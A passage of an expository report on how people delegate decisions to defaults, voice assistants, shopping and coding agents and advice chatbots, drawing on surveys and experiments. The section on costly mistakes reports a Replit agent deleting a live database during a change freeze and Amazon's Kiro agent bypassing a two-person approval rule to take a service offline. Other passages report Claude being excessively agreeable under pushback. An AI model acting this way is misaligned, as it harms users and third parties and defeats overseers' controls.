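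Defaults account for part of the 53% too. Of Vanguard's plans, 89% name a default investment but only 61% enrol people automatically, so most plans without automatic enrolment must still have a default fund for people who sign up without choosing one. The two kinds of plan also differ in their staff and pay, so the 27-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of automatic enrolment.

Only 1% of savers with a single target-date fund moved money between investments in 2025, but as with subscriptions, not making a change is weak evidence of approval.

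### Smaller gains over a career

Automatic enrolment looks less powerful over a whole career. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after each change with 56,000 hired in the year before. Using methods like those of the early studies, they estimated that saving would rise by 2.6% of income. After allowing for what happened later, they estimated a rise of 0.6%.

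Part of the difference arose because employees who had to sign up gradually caught up. Others changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who left a company cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. This shows that savers used their power to undo the saving, but not that they objected to a fund choosing their investments.

Employees also resisted defaults that took more of their pay. In 21 plans with automatic increases, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier research had suggested an acceptance rate of 85%, and in a larger set of Vanguard plans the rate stayed at 60% or more for three years. British workers did not opt out more as the minimum contribution rose from 2% to 8% of pay, though opting out also meant losing more in employer contributions.

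### Buying by voice

Voice shopping had no default, so people with smart speakers had to decide each time to order something aloud. Forecasts of $40 billion a year in voice sales were circulating by 2018, according to MediaPost's *Alexa Hardly Thriving As Commerce Channel*.

In August 2018, the technology news site The Information published leaked figures about Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. Gizmodo Australia (2018) reported that, according to the figures, about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought something by voice so far that year, and about 90% of those buyers had not tried again. If each of the roughly 50 million devices sold had one owner, about a million people had bought something by voice, and about 100,000 of them had tried again. Amazon disputed the figures but offered no others, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their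 voice* (2018).

The figures covered only about seven months, and some recent buyers may not have needed anything else yet. Surveys from the time found that a higher share of speaker owners, 17–35%, had shopped by voice, perhaps because they asked about any past purchase or counted searches. But in a 2020 survey cited by Fortune (2022), only 2% of people said they regularly used voice shopping tools, and 63% had no interest in them.

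Most owners used Alexa only to play music, set timers and turn on lights, according to leaked Amazon documents reported by Tech Monitor. About 20% had used voice commands to hear about deals or track orders, ten times as many as had bought anything. These requests need at most a short answer, and a mistake does almost no harm.

### What voice shoppers could not see

Spoken options are hard to compare because the listener has to remember them. Across fifteen experiments, *Not-so Easy Listening* found that people shopping by voice put off choosing more often than people reading the same information. They also chose the recommended item more often, which is closer to letting the software decide.

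In Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, participants reordered snack bars and learned that their usual product was unavailable. The substitute had larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most participants who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. In another test, it helped listeners to be told directly how the products compared, such as how much more protein the new one had.

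Doubts about price may also have discouraged voice shopping, with some reason. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, found that people who ordered through a voice assistant were more likely to choose a more expensive version with extra benefits than those who used a screen. The researchers think that listening and speaking to a rigid system leaves people less capacity to weigh the choice. Listeners rejected an upgrade in one study and accepted upgrades in the other, but the tasks differed, and people seem to have had trouble comparing options in both. These experiments can't show how many Alexa owners avoided voice shopping because of price.

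Voice shopping probably saved too little effort to make up for this. A shopper who knows which batteries she wants can reorder them on her phone in a few taps, and one who doesn't know will want to see the options.

### Automatic reordering

Amazon's Dash buttons, introduced in 2015, saved customers effort by letting them press a small device to order a particular product, such as washing powder. In January 2019 a Munich court ruled that the buttons broke German consumer law, partly because customers could not see the price when they ordered. Amazon stopped selling them worldwide soon afterwards. It said customers had moved to other methods, including automatic ones such as scheduled deliveries and appliances that reorder their own supplies.

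Amazon's shopping assistant can now schedule repeat deliveries of pet food or paper towels and add sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10, according to The American Bazaar. The customer sets the price limit, an option Dash buttons lacked. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon has also redesigned shopping on its Echo Show speakers, which have screens, so that people can see and compare products before buying by voice or touch.

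Amazon says that when customers explore products with Alexa+, its newer assistant, they make three times more purchases on the device than with the old assistant. It doesn't give the old purchase rate. If that rate was near the one leaked in 2018, most owners still don't shop by voice.

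## What people hand to AI agents and chatbots now

On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). So shoppers mostly used AI for advice and did the buying themselves. People also ask chatbots for advice about their health, jobs and relationships.

### Purchases by agents

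Estimates of AI's role in shopping differ widely because they measure different steps. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. The market research firm EMARKETER forecast that AI platforms would account for 1.5% of online retail sales in 2026. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a lower figure for agents from Ndidi Oteh, head of the consultancy Accenture Song.

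| Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| More than half | Black Friday shoppers who used AI to choose |
| One in five | Shoppers who began their Cyber Week shopping with AI |
| 1.5% | Online retail sales through AI platforms (forecast for 2026) |
| Under 1% | US purchases by agents on Black Friday and Cyber Monday |
| About 0.016% | Black Friday orders that agents placed |

Orders placed by AI agents are growing quickly from almost nothing. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts only orders that an agent completes, from finding the product to paying for it. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that such orders on its network in late November were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. If Manic's ratio held for the same shops and their total orders hardly changed, agents would have placed about one order in 1.2 million a year earlier. Meta's Muse placed 53% of the agent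 orders, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026), so one company's product could explain much of the growth.

The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Shoppers are evidently not reserving agents for cheap items, although early users may be wealthier or buy more electronics. Forter's definition also doesn't exclude orders that the shopper approved at the last step, so some of these purchases may involve less delegation than giving an agent standing permission to buy.

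Shoppers had few places to send an agent. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and EMARKETER notes that Walmart's guidelines stop agents from placing orders. OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 but had dropped it by March 2026, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Shopify's president said in Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) that only about a dozen of the company's millions of merchants were using this kind of technology that March. The low count partly reflects what sellers allow, as with United's limits on booking agents.

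Agents were also unreliable shoppers. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Visa wants to process agents' payments, so it had little reason to make them look bad. Wahba also reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, which may make the next holiday season a better test of demand.

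In the earliest detailed figures, from August 2025, 86.6% of the AI agent traffic tracked by the security company HUMAN Security went to product and search pages. Checkouts were rare, and pages for logging in or viewing past orders made up a small fraction. These counts overstate how much people used agents for research, because a shopper may look at thirty products but needs only one checkout. The mix of pages began to change that autumn.

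### Coding agents that run without approvals

Programmers delegate much more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on its public developer interface. The study looked most closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files, change code and run commands. By default, users must approve each action.

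New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Both can rise because approvals and interruptions are alternative ways to stop a mistake. Someone who approves each action can refuse permission, so she rarely has to interrupt. Someone who has turned approvals off has to step in while the agent is working. If this switch were the only change, and sessions of both kinds had the same number of turns, the figures would imply interruption rates of about 1% with approvals and 21% without:

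new users: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 21% = 9%

The size of that gap suggests that something else changes too. Anthropic thinks experienced users may attempt harder tasks and know better when to intervene. Users also interrupt for reasons other than distrust. In 32% of interruptions they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 7% they had enough help to continue alone.

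The rise in automatic approval could also occur without anyone changing their habits, if the people who use it are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 200 always use automatic approval while 800 never do. If all 200 reach 750 sessions but only 300 of the others do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. The study covered people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so those with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day and are unlikely to be typical of everyone who tried the agent.

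Because automatic approval is off by default, a user who wanted it from the start may take weeks to find the setting, and her switch would then look like growing trust. Still, users have to turn it on themselves, so the 40% is better evidence of a deliberate choice than the share of savers who stay in the fund their employer picked.

People also let the agent work longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released better models. That fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is separate from capability, though users may also have been setting longer tasks. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, perhaps because the new users used the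 agent differently.

### Who decides what in a coding session

A programmer can turn approvals off and still make the main decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

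Claude had more say than a pension fund's execution algorithm because it also made about 30% of the planning decisions. The percentages don't measure how important each decision was, since abandoning a product and renaming a file could each count as one.

People who knew more about a task handed over more of the work. Claude took about five actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice, and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Drivers did the opposite and used navigation most where they knew the roads least. But an expert programmer still saves hours of typing by delegating, and she can give precise instructions and test the result. Anthropic suggests trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output takes more effort.

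Longer turns also change the meaning of the interruption figures. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. Experienced users would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

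### What people approve and what they keep

Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests, according to research cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). That could mean that most requests are sensible or that users have stopped reading them. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Insulin pump users had similar complaints about alarms, but some of them turned off the automation, whereas programmers turn off the checks.

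Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task, which suggests that careless approval is a problem. Letting people write rules in advance worked worse than having them review each action, partly because they set most of the rules to "ask" and so had to decide later anyway.

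About 62% of the practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email and other personal information. These are stated intentions, and a programmer gives up little by refusing if the agent can write code without reading her email. Someone who wants an agent to organise her life would give up much more by refusing the same access.

People who have watched an agent send an email seem to share some of that caution. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks in a test environment. They trusted the agent least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (3.1 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They did not react the same way when it checked the final version of an assignment, although the stakes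 were higher. Some students regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success.

Only the email task sent something to another person, so the study can't separate the effect of an irreversible action from the effect of embarrassment. It also recorded how students felt after the agent had acted, which may not match what they would choose to delegate.

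In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website, such as creating posts and deleting users. Some students had no AI assistant, some were told to rely on one, and others could choose whether to use one. The researchers found no sign that students avoided delegating riskier actions such as deletions. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant. Using it reduced the number of clicks but did not save time.

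The students had no stake in the website's records, so deleting them carried little risk. Only 50 people used the assistant, so the study could also have missed a modest effect. It does suggest that some people delegate much more than others, even with the same tasks and software.

### After a costly mistake

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classified only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. That figure doesn't measure how many tasks ended in something the user couldn't undo. If an agent runs 124 searches and then buys one non-refundable ticket, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but the user still can't undo the purchase.

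Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented failures, defining "agent" broadly enough to include some chatbots. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. The same year Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used Kiro, so they had given it no permission that they could withdraw.

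Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Separating them limits what users risk, as the card vault did in the flight demonstration. Incident databases record the harm in more detail than the interaction that led to it, and they can't show how many users switched an agent off, restricted it or went back to it.

In its study of expertise among Claude Code users, Anthropic examined sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions before the agent had written any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts steered the agent back on course more often, and 15% of their troubled sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% for novices. These figures don't measure how many people gave up on the agent altogether, because someone who abandons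 one session may open another the next day.

More experienced people may limit the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. One interviewee's agent had asked to delete a computer's entire C drive. That interviewee kept backups and preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

### Personal questions for chatbots

People bring many of their life decisions to chatbots that can only give advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed conversations from about 639,000 users in March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of those conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The study left out requests for general information, so it would count a question about whether to stop taking a drug but not one about the drug's side effects.

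| Subject | Share of requests for personal guidance |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% |
| Career | 26% |
| Relationships | 12% |
| Personal finance | 11% |

In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that people often asked for advice at turning points, such as a career move or trouble in a romantic relationship. The 2026 conversations included questions about immigration, medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. Some people said they asked Claude because they could not find or afford a professional. Without a chatbot, they may have had no advice at all. But 22% mentioned having sought help elsewhere, including from friends, family or professionals.

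Some people who ask for advice are unwilling to be contradicted. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, versus an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% where they did not. Someone who argues until the chatbot agrees with her and then follows its advice has made the decision herself. Anthropic could not see what people did after these conversations.

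High stakes don't seem to keep people from using chatbots. In a pilot project, Anthropic let outside researchers write questions for Claude to answer about each conversation in a sample. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a Stanford team classified 56% of the conversations with an actionable task as consequential or high-stakes, including 12% as high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, nearly a quarter were high-stakes. These figures don't measure how much of the decision users handed over.

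### How many people follow the advice

The best evidence on what people do after a chatbot advises them comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The trial recruited 2,302 people in Britain, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then discussed their own situation for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed any advice.

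| Participants | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| All who discussed a personal issue | 75.6% |
| Those whose chatbot had their personal details | 77.7% |
| Those whose chatbot did not | 73.6% |
| Control group, which discussed hobbies | 59.5% |

In the control group, well over half of people said they had followed advice about a hobby, so part of the headline 75.6% probably reflects people's general readiness to try a suggestion or to tell researchers they did. The researchers did not check what participants had done, and someone the chatbot had advised to exercise daily might have answered yes after a single walk.

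The researchers used AI to rate the stakes of each recommended step, based on how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. People said they had followed advice with high or very high stakes in more than 60% of cases, and the rate did not clearly depend on the stakes. The rate was 62% among people who described their problem as very severe, the lowest for any level of severity.

The trial is weaker evidence about major decisions than it sounds. Most participants raised fairly ordinary problems, few received advice in the highest category, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to serious dilemmas. They also filtered out potentially harmful replies and told participants to treat the advice with caution. The trial shows that many people will act on a chatbot's suggestion about their own lives, but not that most would leave a job or refuse an operation because a chatbot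 suggested it.

Following the advice did not make people measurably better off than talking about hobbies. Those who discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse straight after the conversation than those who discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up there was no difference. People who said they had followed advice reported greater improvement, but this was also true of those whose advice was about hobbies. People who followed advice may already have been more motivated to change.

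### Following financial advice for a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when people routinely follow a chatbot's advice about money. They asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI model for advice on spending and investing. Simulated people then used these messages to consult GPT-5.2 once a year, from age 22 to as late as 89.

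For each simulated year, the researchers picked a message from a survey respondent similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's. The model gave its advice in words, then converted it into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation applied those amounts, added random changes in wages, jobs and investment returns, and carried the results into the next year.

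The advice was mostly sensible by the standards of economic theory. Under it, almost everyone over 30 built up a sizeable reserve, and more than 99% of people held shares, mostly through diversified funds. The proportion of their money in the stock market fell after age 45. Following the advice would have moved most of the survey respondents closer to what economists recommend.

GPT-5.2 was worse at responding to events. Someone who loses her job can use her savings to keep her spending roughly steady, but people who followed GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending too sharply. They also spent too little in retirement, and their mix of investments drifted with the markets, unlike a robo-adviser's portfolio. The spending advice improved when the researchers replaced people's messages with a detailed one of their own, so part of the problem was what people asked.

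The simulation assumes that people follow all the model's recommendations every year, which amounts to delegating their finances, although a real person would still have to move the money herself. Small differences in advice then add up. Average wealth at retirement was about 5% higher with messages written by men than with messages written by women, because the model recommended holding more shares in reply to the men's messages. Two thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women asked. The rest arose because GPT-5.2 gave different advice on the same message depending on whether the researchers labelled it as coming from a man or a woman. A woman who followed the advice for forty years would be unlikely to notice, since she would see only the answers to her own questions.

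## What experiments and surveys say about letting a machine choose

In real cases, several possible causes usually change together. The insulin pump that interrupted its users less, for example, also dosed better. In an experiment, researchers can change one feature and hold the rest constant. Psychologists have run many such tests of whether people prefer a machine's judgment or a person's, and the two best-known sets of results seem to contradict each other.

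### After the algorithm makes a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played university admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast the percentile at which real business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In a practice round, some participants made 15 forecasts and then learned the right answers, some saw the model's forecasts and the answers, some did both, and some skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

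Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This also happened when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, and when participants chose between the model and another person instead of themselves. Seeing a person's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose that person.

People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. The people who saw it do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments that difference could be due to chance.

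Participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, but in the student task it was off by about 23 percentiles on average. The participants themselves were off by about 27. Those who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still bet on the human.

Drivers in Berlin were more forgiving, and most kept asking for route guidance after it malfunctioned. One reason may be that a driver can reject a single turn, while participants in the experiment had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none.

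### A very small power to adjust

The same researchers tested that explanation in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020). They asked 288 people to forecast 20 teenagers' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

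Another experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Being able to adjust a model's forecast by at most 2 percentiles gives people very little control. If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile, a participant who is sure he belongs at the 80th can submit 62 at most. Yet this limit worked about as well as a limit of 10 percentiles. Participants who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average.

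Letting people adjust the model improved their forecasts overall, because more of them used it. But too much freedom could cancel the benefit. In the airline task, people who could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts chose the model more often than those who could change nothing (77% against 47%), but their forecasts were no more accurate.

In the last experiment, participants used the model before deciding whether to keep it. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more likely to choose it again.

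An override may therefore encourage people to delegate even if they seldom use it and it changes little. Students similarly disclosed more about themselves when they could tick a box to give permission to publish. A company could exploit this by offering a control that does almost nothing. But participants in these forecasting tasks could earn at most $5, and people deciding about an operation or a mortgage might notice how little control they had.

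### When an algorithm's advice counts for more

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. The researchers truthfully told some participants that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses.

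They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 after the algorithm's advice and to 149 after the same advice from people. The algorithm's advice got 50% more weight, but people still gave it less weight than their own guess, even though it was nearly perfect.

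Other experiments found the same preference when people forecast how popular songs would be and whether one person would find another attractive. When the researchers asked other academics to predict the attraction result, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that most participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it over the human. Those experiments therefore show people abandoning an algorithm more than refusing to try one.

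People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on which human it is compared with. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Apparent distrust of machines is partly trust in one's own judgment, which experts may have more of. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

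This fits the contrast between elevator passengers, who gave up an operator's judgment, and insulin pump users, who gave up their own.

Some people seem to have a settled preference. *In Praise of Computation* reports that, across varied settings, people split about evenly when offered a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

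### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results with a meta-analysis, pooling the findings of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. Their theory is that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

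The researchers expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between people's average responses to AI and to a human, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means people preferred AI. The average was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of people in the first case would rate the AI above the human's average rating, and about 31% in the second.

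The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below leave out eight extreme results. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in about 80% of comparable new studies.

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
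| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row is the most informative. People resisted an AI they thought more capable than a human if they wanted to be treated as individuals, so better performance alone may not persuade them. But the ranges are wide enough that, even in the most favourable conditions, a new study could find that people prefer a human. The theory therefore predicts averages better than particular cases.

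People also ask chatbots about their health and careers, which seems to conflict with the theory because they would probably want personal treatment on those subjects. One explanation is that the experiments compared an AI with a human, while some chatbot users have no professional to ask. Chatbots can also respond to the details of someone's situation in ways earlier software could not. The newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, so few if any participants could have used ChatGPT.

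### Whether resistance is fading

Two other meta-analyses found that people on average slightly preferred humans, but that the preference was shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) examined two decades of experiments with about 76,000 people and found an average effect of −0.21. The effect approached zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of how competent AI is. An article of the same title from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, dates much of the decline to the years since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

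Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from about 119,000 people and found an average of −0.15. After adjustment for differences between the studies, acceptance rose by 0.02 a year. At that rate the average reluctance would disappear in

0.15 ÷ 0.02 = 7.5 years

This is only a rough guide. The experiments from different years tested different people, tasks and software, so part of the trend could come from what researchers chose to study. The meta-analyses probably also share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each drew on separate ones.

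Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less when it acted with little or no human intervention than when it only gave advice. The difference in acceptance was 0.34, more than twice the average reluctance. Shoppers showed the same pattern on Black Friday, when more than half used AI to choose but agents placed very few orders.

Acceptance was also lower for moral decisions, for tasks involving sensitive personal data and for AI that imitated people. It was higher for AI that people saw as more capable than humans, and higher for general-purpose systems than for specialised ones. Describing the AI as reliable made no clear difference, which is surprising given the experiments on algorithms' mistakes, although reading that a system is reliable is different from watching it make a mistake.

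The meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Designers should probably test their own product before relying on either result.

It is unclear whether artificial experiments overstate or understate people's resistance to letting software decide. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, which suggests that lab experiments exaggerate the resistance. In Li and colleagues' data, however, acceptance was lower when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitudes, but only after adjustment for other differences between studies. The unadjusted averages, −0.17 for behaviour and −0.12 for attitudes, were too close to tell apart.

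### Giving up control for a better result

Asking people whether they want control is not very informative, because they can say yes without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, they have to weigh control against other things they want. For example, a person might choose between an algorithm that earns 7% on her savings but allows her no veto and a human adviser who earns 5% and consults her before every change. By varying the return, the amount of control and who decides, researchers can estimate how much each matters to people.

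In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three experiments in which 841 people chose between algorithms and humans for financial and romantic decisions. They found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Control and better outcomes both affected the choices, and their relative importance depended on the kind of decision.

This makes the 2015 experiments look less like evidence of a fixed dislike of algorithms. A person who rejects one may be refusing to give up control, and might also reject a human who gave her none. A single figure for the value of control would also be misleading, because someone may insist on a veto over whom she dates but give up a veto over her savings for a better return, or the reverse.

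Changing the setting can also reduce resistance. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments that tried to make people less averse to algorithms. The attempts had a modest average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting worked best, at 0.55. Promising examples include telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. Neither improves the algorithm, so greater acceptance afterward is not evidence that people have judged it more accurately.

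### What shoppers say about agents

In surveys from 2026, people's answers about trusting AI to shop depended heavily on the question. In one by the consultancy Accenture, 74% said they would trust a shopping agent over their best friend, but only 9% would let it buy on its own. The research firm Gartner found that at most 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions.

The 74% and the 9% are compatible. A best friend may know nothing about washing machines, so preferring an agent's advice to hers takes fairly little trust. The shopper can also reject that advice, whereas an agent that buys unaided spends her money without her approval. A headline about trust would suggest that shoppers are ready to delegate, but the answers to the second question suggest that most want only advice.

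Gartner and Accenture both sell advice to businesses deciding what to do about AI, and Accenture also sells help with building it. Both have a reason to publish striking numbers, and Accenture has a reason to make shoppers seem enthusiastic. Accenture's 9% figure is more believable than its 74% figure because it goes against that interest and is close to Gartner's result.

Neither result predicts how many purchases agents will make. Someone who would let an agent reorder cat food but not choose a sofa could reasonably answer yes or no to a general question about purchases. Even 9% is far above agents' share of Black Friday orders, but many shops blocked agents, and a willing shopper would not use one for every purchase.

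### Forty-five everyday tasks

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about specific tasks instead. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from finding recipes to coping with emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

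The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%, so most answers fell in between.

| Area | Average (0–4) | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17% |
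| Work | 1.96 | 11% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10% |

The order broadly fits the idea that people resist AI where they want personal treatment. In mental health, 32% wanted the AI to do nothing, about twice the overall rate. But one in ten wanted it to handle the whole task, so a serious subject does not stop everyone from delegating.

People were divided on personal finance, with 19% wanting no help and 17% wanting the AI to do everything. Both answers were slightly more common than average. The high score for communication should be read cautiously because it averages five tasks. The students who watched an agent email a professor trusted it less with that email than with their other tasks.

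People who wanted some help also described how the AI should provide it. About 66% of their usable answers asked it to assist, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and see it as a recurring preference, but only 9% of answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. The question did not ask about such control, so others may have taken it for granted, but 9% is too small a share to show that most people insist on it.

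### What predicted the wish to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each attitude, holding constant the other attitudes, the area of life, and respondents' age, income, education, politics and experience with AI.

| Difference between ratings | Change in how much AI should do (0–4) |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for AI to lead when working with a human | +0.20 |
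| Had already used AI for the task | +0.16 |
| One point more expected financial savings | +0.07 |
| One point more worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | 0.00 |

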